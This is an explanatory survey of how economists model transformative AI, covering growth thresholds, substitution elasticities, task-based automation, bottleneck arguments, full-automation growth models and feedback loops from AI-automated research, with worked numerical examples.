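# How the fields of economics model transformative AI

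## Transformative AI as economists define it, and their basic tools

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Economists took the term from philanthropy, where Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used it in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Their work on it now includes growth theory, labour economics, public finance and asset pricing. In 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek, who have led much of this work, helped organise a public statement warning that the change could be larger and far faster than the Industrial Revolution (McKendrick 2026).

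*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) uses scarcity to explain why the effects of AI could be so large. Before industrialisation, land was the scarce input. Population grew to whatever the land could feed, and labour was cheap. Machines and steady technical progress then made labour the scarce input, and living standards in advanced economies rose about twentyfold. If AI and robots could do what people do, firms could add labour by building more machines. Growth would speed up, and human work would lose the scarcity that made it valuable. Both effects depend on how well machines can substitute for people, and much of the economics consists of working out how close a substitute they would have to be.

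### Definitions by effect and by ability

Economists define transformative AI by its effect, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability and usually means an AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, makes the same distinction between outcomes and the technology itself. An AGI that cost too much to run would transform very little, while a collection of narrower systems might transform a great deal if it covered the expensive parts of production.

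Definitions based on the share of tasks that AI can do fall somewhere between the two. The investor Vinod Khosla, for example, has proposed a threshold of 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. A problem with these definitions is that people move on to new tasks as machines take over old ones. According to the 2024 draft, machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800.

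*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI by its effect on total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. According to the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the definition requires AI to raise TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average. AI might do this through new goods and production processes, by making cognitive labour abundant relative to other inputs, or through new kinds of organisation. If the historical average is roughly 1 percent a year, the threshold is 3 to 5 percent, at which TFP doubles in 14 to 23 years instead of 70.

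Davidson's (2021) report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used a much higher threshold. It examined whether gross world product, the output of all countries together, could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. At that rate it would double in under three years. Income per head in the leading economies has grown at about 2 percent a year since 1900. Davidson called growth above 30 percent "explosive", a word that growth theorists often reserve for growth whose rate keeps rising. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had earlier defined transformative AI, in a draft report, as AI that drives world growth to 20 to 30 percent a year.

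A 2025 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) started from the technology's abilities instead. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that contributors had to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center" and work out what it would mean for their own specialism. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and refers to millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster. Starting from abilities seems right for research, because a model that assumed a fivefold rise in TFP growth could hardly explain that rise.

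### A hard case: great mathematics, ordinary growth

Suppose an AI system solves famous open problems in mathematics while gross domestic product (GDP) keeps growing at about 2 percent a year. This is close to the situation in late 2026. Output per hour in American business rose 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter, compared with an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Such an AI is not transformative by the TFP threshold, or at least not yet, and it falls far short of a 30 percent threshold.

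Mathematical ability alone does not meet the ability-based description. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, the source of the NBER's assumption, includes proving unsolved theorems among the system's abilities, but it also requires more intelligence than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, days or weeks of independent work, control of laboratory equipment, and millions of copies. A system that met the whole list could still leave growth at 2 percent for some years, because the list has no requirement about output. Amodei expects such delays: cells and animals take time to grow, the necessary data may not exist, and the law on clinical trials applies however intelligent the researcher is. GDP also counts goods and services at market prices, so a published theorem, which has no price, adds to output only later, if someone uses it to make something that sells.

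Outcome-based definitions have their own weakness, which is that an economy crosses the threshold only once the change has arrived, and the statistics may lag even further. Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, describes a "productivity J-curve". Firms that adopt a broad new technology spend years training staff and redesigning their processes. National accounts count the cost of this work but mostly ignore the asset it creates, so they understate productivity at first. Later, when that asset helps to produce output, they overstate it. Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that for other technologies the understatement could last well over a decade. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) had earlier contrasted impressive new technologies with disappointing productivity statistics. The J-curve is a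 good reason for patience, but people can also use it to excuse any bad figure unless they say in advance when the gains should appear.

A single strong quarter does not settle the matter either. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, also shows two quarters of 2025 with growth of 0.2 percent or less, and links the latest upward revision partly to investment in software and the AI buildout. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the AI it runs never makes anyone more productive. Labour productivity has changed more steadily. By Syverson's figures, it has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5 percent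 in the 2010s. Syverson doubts that AI alone started this acceleration, since AI investment was still small when it began. Productivity grew faster, at nearly 3 percent a year, in the boom of 1995 to 2004, without being called transformative.

### Production functions, shares and substitution

A production function is an equation that turns inputs into output. A common one, the Cobb-Douglas function, is

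Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is TFP. Models of AI usually treat compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI, as a form of capital. If A rises by 1 percent, the same people and machines produce 1 percent more. Economists cannot observe A directly; they calculate it as whatever growth remains after they subtract the contributions of capital and labour. Labour productivity is a simpler measure, output per hour, and it also rises when workers merely get more equipment.

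In competitive markets the exponent 1−α equals the labour share, the fraction of income paid to workers. It is about 60 percent in recent models of the US economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures it for nonfarm businesses only, reports 52.7 percent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947.

This function puts the growth thresholds on a common scale. In the long run, investment makes capital grow as fast as output, which magnifies any gain in TFP. At a labour share of 60 percent, TFP growth of 3 to 5 percent a year yields growth in output per worker of about 5 to 8.5 percent. Growth of 30 percent would require TFP growth of about 17 percent. We can therefore infer little about one threshold from a result about the other. If machines could replace labour entirely, output could also grow because machines built more machines. Growth accounting would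 attribute the increase to capital, and TFP might barely move, so an economy could meet Davidson's threshold without meeting the TFP one.

Whether machines can replace labour to that extent is a matter of the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1 percent. Cobb-Douglas fixes it at one. A more general function lets it take any value σ:

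Y = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

In a simple example, an economy starts with one unit each of machines and labour, its output is 1, and workers receive half of that output. The quantity of machines then rises to 100 units while labour stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Output | Labour share | Wage, as a multiple of the old wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
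| 2 | 30.25 | 9% | 5.5 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 1% | 1 |

When the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour (σ) is below one, the scarce input limits total output and collects nearly all the income. When σ is above one, labour's share of income collapses, yet at σ = 2 the wage is five and a half times its original level. Adding machines never lowers the wage in this function, though it may leave it unchanged. Studying falling wages therefore requires a model in which machines take over work that people used to do.

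### The task-based model

In a task-based model, output comes from many tasks, and firms give each one to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Suppose every surveyor's report on a house requires the same three tasks. An hour of the surveyor's time costs $30, and a unit of compute, along with any robot it has to control, costs $10.

| Task | Cost with a person | Cost with a machine | Who does it |
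|---|---|---|---|
| Read the property records | 2 hours, $60 | 0.2 units, $2 | Machine |
| Write the valuation | 1 hour, $30 | 4 units, $40 | Person |
| Inspect the building | 3 hours, $90 | 30 units, $300 | Person |

The machine can do all three tasks, but it is cheaper than a person only for the records. Replacing an hour of human work takes 0.1 units of compute for the records, 4 for the valuation and 10 for the inspection. An hour of human work costs as much as 3 units of compute, so a task is automated only if replacing an hour of work takes less than 3 units. A person would still do the valuation more cheaply, even if the machine could write it in seconds. Automating the records lowers the cost of a report from $180 to $122.

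If the price of compute then falls to $5 a unit, the cut-off rises to 6. The machine now does the valuation for $20, and the report costs $111. The surveyor still does the inspection for $90, so a report would cost at least that much even if the other tasks became free. Economists call a task like the inspection a bottleneck.

Both changes so far are automation, meaning that AI does a task outright. Augmentation means that AI makes a person more productive at a task. Suppose camera software, at negligible cost, halves the time an inspection takes. The surveyor still does the inspection, now for $45, and the report costs $66. Augmentation is not necessarily better for surveyors than automation. Each report now needs an hour and a half of human work instead of three, so total hours fall unless customers order at least twice as many reports. Customers will order some more because the price has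 dropped, which is why Syverson argues that doubling productivity would not cut employment in half. Whether a change counts as automation or augmentation also depends on whether one looks at the task or the whole job. Software that reads the records automates that task, but it augments the surveyor, who can now finish more reports in a week.

The example holds the wage at $30, which is reasonable for one trade but not for a whole economy. General equilibrium analysis solves for all wages and prices together. If firms everywhere automated at once, displaced workers would look for other jobs and might push the wage down. At a wage of $15, with compute still at $5, the valuation costs $15 by hand and $20 by machine, so the task returns to the surveyor. Cheaper reports also leave customers with money to spend elsewhere, and the extra demand for compute may raise its price, so the net effect can't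 be determined from one surveyor's office.

### Forecasts, scenarios and limits

A forecast gives a probability, or at least a best guess, for an outcome by some date. Davidson reports that Cotra's draft put the chance of transformative AI at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. He also cites a survey in which experts expected world income per person to grow by an average of 2.1 percent a year to 2100.

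A scenario is an account of what would follow from a set of assumptions, without an estimate of how likely they are. Korinek and Donghyun Suh compared a scenario in which AI automates tasks as gradually as in past decades with others in which transformative AI arrives within 5 or 20 years. Wages rise in the gradual scenario but collapse in the transformative ones, even as output grows more than tenfold. Korinek wants to find policies that would work reasonably well in all of them. The country of geniuses is also a scenario, and Agrawal and colleagues claim only that its probability is above zero.

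Many of the most quoted results are theorems about limits rather than forecasts or scenarios. They give the value that one quantity in a model approaches as another grows without bound. In the substitution example, when σ = 0.5, output never quite doubles, however many machines the economy adds. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary of the NBER volume, Pascual Restrepo shows that labour's share of income approaches zero in the long run even if people keep some economic role. The theorem doesn't give a date, and it doesn't by itself imply that wages fall, because a smaller share of a much larger output can still mean higher wages.

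The fields of economics put these tools to different questions.

| Field | Main question about transformative AI |
|---|---|
| Growth theory | How fast can output grow if machines do most work, including research? |
| Labour economics | What happens to wages, jobs and the labour share? |
| Industrial organisation | Who sells AI, and how much of its value do buyers keep? |
| Organisational economics | What do firms still do, and who decides, when expertise is cheap? |
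| Public finance | What can governments tax if income from work shrinks? |
| Finance | How do interest rates and asset prices respond to the prospect of rapid growth or catastrophe? |
| Welfare economics | How much risk is worth accepting for higher consumption? |

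## Growth theory: output when some tasks still need people

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026). *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers mostly to bottlenecks. How much bottlenecks limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and they disappear if machines can do every task.

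### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

Economists usually start from a theorem that Charles Hulten proved in 1978. In a competitive economy, a small fall in the cost of a task raises TFP by the size of the fall times the task's share of total spending. Reading the property records took a third of the surveyor's $180, so a 10 percent saving on that task would save 3.3 percent on the whole report. A 10 percent saving on a task that makes up a thousandth of total spending would raise TFP by only a hundredth of a percent, whether the saving came from a better filing system or a superhuman AI.

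Daron Acemoglu of MIT applied the theorem to generative AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by multiplying four numbers.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work, by value, that AI can affect | 19.9% | Ratings of tasks against models of the GPT-4 era |
| Part of that work where AI will pay within ten years | 23% | A study of the cost of installing computer vision |
| Saving on labour in those tasks | 27% | Average of two studies of early AI assistants |
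| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | about 53% | Industry accounts |

The product is about 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu then lowered it to 0.53 percent because he thought the two studies covered unusually easy tasks.

The first three factors are now out of date. The 23 percent was always a stand-in, since it describes cameras and image recognition at early-2020s prices. The Penn Wharton forecast in Cunningham's compendium *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) has 40 percent of labour income exposed to automation, twice Acemoglu's figure. The 27 percent measures how much an AI assistant helped workers who still did the job, and AI now does some of those jobs on its own. In the Stanford talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) cites an Anthropic model that beat every human who took the company's two-hour coding exam. Labour's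 share of costs has changed much less.

Suppose that AI can affect 40 percent of work, that using it is profitable for all of that work, and that it saves 50 percent of the labour cost. The same multiplication gives nearly 11 percent over the decade, or about 1 percent a year, which is sixteen times Acemoglu's figure. Other economists had already produced higher estimates than his. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year. Goldman Sachs, also in Cunningham's compendium, expected AI to add about 1.5 points a year to labour productivity growth in the decade after wide adoption. Better inputs therefore turn a negligible effect into one comparable with the internet boom of the 1990s, but still far below 10 percent a year.

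The theorem is exact only for small changes, though. When a task becomes very cheap, its share of spending changes, and the elasticity of substitution determines whether that share rises or falls.

### What free software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take the extreme case. Suppose AI makes software infinitely productive. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP; call this share s. If the elasticity σ between software and everything else is below one, output rises by the factor

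(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is one, and output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or 2.04 percent. Economists also call bottlenecks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Michael Kremer's related "O-ring" theory of 1993 is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

This calculation assumes that the people and machines that used to produce software stay idle. If they move to other tasks and are equally useful there, those tasks get 1/(1−s) times as many inputs as before, and output rises by a further factor of 1/(1−s). The exponent becomes 1/(1−σ), the same as the exponent on labour in Jones and Tonetti's model when labour concentrates on fewer tasks. At σ = 0.5 output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s)², or 4.1 percent, which is about double the earlier gain but still small.

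The table gives the factor by which output rises, for software and for a much larger case in which AI makes a third of the economy free. Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that all cognitive work accounts for a third of the economy, or half of all pay to labour.

| Elasticity σ | Free software, inputs stay | Free software, inputs move | Free cognitive work, inputs stay | Free cognitive work, inputs move |
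|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.029 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.020 | 1.041 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.062 | 1.084 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 38 | 58 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

For any finite amount of software, output changes smoothly as the elasticity σ passes one. The jump to "no limit" at one occurs only when the amount of software is infinite. If the economy has a million times as much software and other inputs stay fixed, output rises by 2 percent at σ = 0.5, by 15 percent at σ = 0.9 and by 32 percent at σ = 1. The gains are far larger when σ is well above one. At σ = 2, the same increase in software multiplies output by 440.

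Jones and Tonetti give two kinds of evidence that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low. The first is that studies of substitution between capital and labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can also respond to prices by switching a task from people to machines. The second is that the share of income going to information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen as it got cheaper. I find the second argument more persuasive than the first, though it would be stronger if computers had ever been able to do most of what people do.

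The choice of elasticity matters a great deal for cognitive work, and the values used have fallen. Earlier slides by Jones and Tonetti (2026), also called *Past Automation and Future AI*, used 0.5, at which free cognitive work would raise output by 50 percent. The March paper uses 0.3, which cuts the gain to less than 20 percent. By the summer, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) was reporting a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by only 19 percent. That result requires an elasticity of 0.2, and at 0.5 the same change would double output.

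### Past automation and simulated futures

In practice, machines take over tasks gradually. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models that process. Each round of automation spreads machines over more tasks and concentrates people on fewer. More labour then goes into each remaining human task, which raises output in the tasks that limit production. Growth may still be held down for as long as some tasks need people, but it can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

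Jones and Tonetti add machines that improve over time, and they measure the process in American data. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine's cost falls to that of a person, so at the moment of the switch it gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the speed of machines. In their accounting,

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

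where the baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of growth. For American private business since 1950, TFP grew 1.2 percent a year and capital's share of income averaged 35 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people, which leaves a baseline of roughly zero. Had firms stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, while the existing machines kept improving, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth.

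These figures rest on what the paper calls a "heroic" measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. According to the tool's estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, as machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If the true rate were half that, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the data would no longer show that automation drove growth. The paper's account of the past is therefore much less secure than the arithmetic of weak links.

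In Jones and Tonetti's projections, output funds research, which improves machines and speeds up automation. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, growth rises gradually from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. Growth over the next 75 years is nearly the same whether machines can eventually do every task or people must always do 3 percent of them. After that, growth explodes in the first case and falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, in the second.

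If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But this path starts at 4.2 percent growth, about twice the actual US rate, so its dates make sense only if the acceleration had already begun. It better describes how growth would accelerate from an unknown starting date.

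### When machines can do everything

Full automation changes the mathematics because capital, unlike labour, is something an economy can produce. In the Cobb-Douglas function with a labour share of 60 percent, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 32 percent. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, until new investment merely replaces what wears out. If machines do all the work, doubling them doubles output. Labour drops out of the production function, which becomes Y = B × K, and the growth rate is

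g = i × B − δ

where i is the share of output that the economy invests, B is output per unit of capital and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023) reviews models of this kind, and economists often cite it for the possibility of explosive growth. The formula does not guarantee explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti's values for the present economy are 20 percent for investment, 5 percent for wear and a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output, so B is 0.4 and the formula gives growth of 3 percent a year. If machines did everything but produced no more per dollar of capital than today's economy does with people's help, growth would barely speed up. With B still at 0.4, growth of 15 percent would require the economy to invest half its output. Growth of 30 percent at today's investment rate would require machines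 to produce their own value in about seven months instead of two and a half years.

If B keeps rising because the machines get better, the growth rate keeps rising too, and growth explodes. An earlier version of the survey by Trammell and Korinek reserves the name "Type II growth explosion" for a stronger result, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. No physical economy can do that, so this result is best read as a sign that the model leaves out some limit.

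Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the results of these models depend on a knife-edge condition. Growth eventually settles down if doubling everything an economy can accumulate yields slightly less than double the output, but output accelerates toward infinity if it yields slightly more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), of the research group Epoch AI, reply that returns should be increasing, since a larger AI workforce also produces more ideas. The objection is right about the distant future but weak for the first few decades. Suppose land and other fixed resources have a 5 percent share and an elasticity of substitution of one with machines. After a hundredfold expansion of capital, output per unit of capital would be only about a fifth lower, and an economy that invested half its output would add 11 percent to its machines each year instead of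 15. Resources with a lower elasticity, perhaps energy, would limit growth much sooner.

### What double-digit growth would need

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas (2026) accept that growth theory permits explosive growth, and they expect AI's abilities to keep growing very fast. But they think annual growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They first advise thinking about the level of income that a growth rate implies. A country that doubles its income in 15 years grows at 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, it would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

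That is a useful check on casually quoted growth rates, but it relies on intuition about what seems like a lot. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu points out that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. They could copy existing technology, which the leading economy cannot do, but their experience suggests that construction and labour markets can support growth that fast.

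Moll and Imas list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People continue to spend heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The speed of automation matters even more here than the elasticity of substitution. In a simulation from Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, with an elasticity of about 0.6, growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of useful tasks. The formula for free software gives a similar result at that elasticity if inputs can be reallocated. Making 30 percent of the economy free would multiply output by 2.4, which adds about 20 percent a year if the transition takes five years and under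 5 percent if it takes twenty. Even at Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, a five-year transition would add over 10 percent a year. Machines would need about 21 years to take over 30 percent of the remaining tasks at the past rate of automation in private business, and eight or nine years at the computer industry's rate.

The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth to exceed even the faster pace, reaching at least 30 percent by 2040. The blogger predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around 2030, and argues that Jones and Tonetti could not have seen the change coming because their data end between 2017 and 2023. The point about the data is fair, but the robot forecast is much shakier because it takes a trend that researchers measured mostly on cognitive tasks and extends it to physical work. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading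 more than 20 years after the American defence agency DARPA held its 2005 race.

Responding to the January version of Jones and Tonetti's model, Coey gives several reasons why automation might go faster than it has in the past. One is that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks together, whereas firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. But firms have always had that incentive, and the historical data already include its effects, so the argument works only if AI makes spending on hard-to-automate tasks more effective than before. Coey also proposes adding "digital workers", a stock of AI labour that grows with investment. Since capital in the model can already replace people task by task, this would matter mainly if digital workers could do many tasks at once.

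A further suggestion of Coey's seems to me the strongest.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a machine or a person does each task, and people improve at their own tasks by an assumed 0.5 percent a year. If AI helped nurses and electricians work 3 percent faster each year, growth could continue at 3 percent even if machines never took over those jobs.

Continued spending is a harder condition to meet, because machine-made goods can take up a smaller share of spending as they get cheaper. An industry contributes to GDP growth in proportion to its share of spending. Suppose machine-made goods grow by 25 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent. If each accounts for half of spending, the economy grows by 13 percent. If machine-made goods become so cheap that their share falls to a tenth, it grows by 3.4 percent. Computers have already followed this pattern. In Ghosts of Electricity's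 *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move towards a "relational sector", where part of the value of a good or service comes from a human providing it.

Bayesian Investor replies that care for dementia patients or professional sport may stay human without slowing the industries that matter for expansion, because robots can build robots whether or not a nurse is available. This is correct about physical production, but GDP would grow as fast as the robot industry only if that industry took a large share of spending. Investment is now about a fifth of output, so this would require either a great investment boom or consumers who want far more of what machines make.

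The worry that automation will leave too few buyers goes back at least to the writer Martin Ford. Ghosts of Electricity's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes his argument that workers are also the customers, so an economy that automates their jobs away loses its market. Yet every dollar of output is also somebody's income. If machine owners receive it, they can spend or invest it, and demand falls short only if they try to save more than firms want to invest. Investment looks like the tighter constraint. As the arithmetic of full automation showed, even machines that can do everything produce ordinary growth if the economy invests only a fifth of its output. People who expect explosive growth answer that high returns would attract the investment, which is plausible, but factories and power stations also take time to build.

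Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but hasten the harm, since an attacker needs to break only one link. A single cyberattack that cost 5 percent of GDP would lower growth for a year, then raise it during the recovery. Attacks would permanently reduce growth from 10 percent to 5 percent only if the losses rose by about another 5 percent of GDP every year. Cyber incidents could do more damage by deterring firms from adopting AI at all. Erdil and Besiroglu weighed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and failures to align AI, and concluded that none decisively rules it out, which is a weaker claim than saying that explosive growth is likely.

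Automated research, covered in the next section, may not be strictly necessary. With full automation and half of output invested, the economy in the earlier example grew at 15 percent without any improvement in its machines. Faster technical progress would allow the same growth with less investment. Moll and Imas's list is therefore somewhat too strict in requiring all five assumptions, although an economy without explosive research would depend even more on automation and investment.

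In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against explosive growth, while the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen stake a total of $60,000 on it. MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because growth is measured from the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession will not count. The terms also exclude AI systems from the population.

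The four-to-one odds imply a break-even probability of 20 percent. This is only a rough guide to what the parties believe, since a dollar may matter less to people after explosive growth. The bet is also narrower than the essay, because Moll would still win if growth reached 12 percent in 2032, even though that would refute his and Imas's prediction.

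## Growth theory: growth when AI does the research

Acemoglu's estimate left out research. He thought large changes to the process of science were unlikely within ten years, as Agrawal, McHale and Oettl note in *AI in Science* (2026). Yet AI may affect growth most through research, because better technology raises output everywhere and could also produce better AI, which would do more research. Whether that loop speeds up or dies away depends largely on how quickly research gets harder.

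### The ideas production function

Growth theorists describe research with an equation for the production of ideas. In semi-endogenous growth theory, a common form is

g = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, S is the effective number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; at lower values, some of them repeat what others are doing. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 3, then by the time technology has doubled, the same researchers achieve only an eighth of their former growth rate.

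In Paul Romer's theory of 1990, β is zero, and a constant number of researchers sustains growth forever. When β is positive, a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Growth stays steady only if research effort keeps rising, and in the long run

growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. At a return of one third, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent.

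Harder research normally rules out explosive growth because better technology does not quickly produce more human researchers, so nothing makes S accelerate. Extra research effort raises growth only for a while. At a return of one third, permanently doubling the number of researchers eventually leaves technology 26 percent above its old path, with growth back at its old rate.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether β is positive by dividing growth rates by the effective number of researchers. In every industry, product and group of firms they examined, research effort had risen substantially while output per researcher had fallen sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to Chicago Booth's summary of the study, keeping up the pace of improvement took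 almost 24 times as many researchers for corn and soybeans and six to ten times as many for cotton and wheat, and the same growth across 15,000 American companies would take 15 times as many researchers as 30 years earlier. Duplication could explain part of this decline, but the cause matters less for long-run growth because the long-run rate depends only on the ratio λ/β.

Chip research is less discouraging than the 18-fold figure suggests. Chip density doubled about every two years, or about 20 times over four decades, while research effort doubled about four times. The return to chip research was therefore close to 5 doublings of density per doubling of effort, far above the one third in the example.

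### A loop in one sector

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1966 that an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". In the equation, AI makes a difference because S can now grow with A. Suppose an AI company has a fixed number of chips and a fixed human staff. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much AI work. If AI does a share f of the research tasks, and the tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, then research effort rises in proportion to A^f. Growth accelerates if

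f × (λ/β) > 1

With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the return to research is 2 and the threshold is half of all research tasks. The first doubling of software efficiency takes a year.

| Share of research tasks done by AI | Years for the first four doublings | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1, 1.19, 1.41, 1.68 | Growth slows towards zero |
| 50% | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Growth stays constant |
| 75% | 1, 0.84, 0.71, 0.59 | Efficiency becomes infinite after 6.3 years |
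| 100% | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 | Efficiency becomes infinite after 3.4 years |

At 25 percent, AI still shortens the second doubling from 1.41 years to 1.19. But each improvement increases the difficulty of research by more than it increases the AI workforce.

### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the loop to the whole economy. Its model links several research sectors, so that progress in AI software or computer hardware raises the productivity of research elsewhere. AI does some tasks in each sector and people do the rest. The amount of AI labour depends on the quality of the software and chips, and on how many chips the economy has bought.

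Suppose AI labour rises by 1 percent. In the technological feedback loop, AI helps to improve software and chips, and the improvements add to AI labour. In the economic feedback loop, AI raises the output of ordinary goods and services, partly by improving the technology that produces them, and the economy spends some of the extra output on more chips. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together turn the original 1 percent into more than 1 percent of further AI labour. A simplified version of the condition is

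f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_Y + f_A × r_A / s > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does: f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research, f_Y in production and f_A in all other research. Each r is the return to research in the corresponding sector, and s is the labour share. Dividing by s accounts for the ordinary capital that firms add when productivity rises.

The table uses round values: returns of 1 for software, 5 for hardware and one third for other research, and a labour share of 60 percent.

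| Link | 5% automated everywhere | 20% automated everywhere | Software 100%, the rest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Production | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Other research | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.38 | 1.51 | 1.33 |

The total reaches 1 when AI does 13 percent of tasks in every sector. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report the same threshold in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the research. They also find that automating 8 percent of tasks would double long-run growth.

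The threshold is this low largely because the return to hardware research is so high. Automating a hardware research task counts five times as much as automating a production task in the sum above, and about ten times as much in the paper's shorter account. If the return to hardware research were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 28 percent. The high return comes from decades of shrinking transistors, which may be a poor guide to the next decade of chip design.

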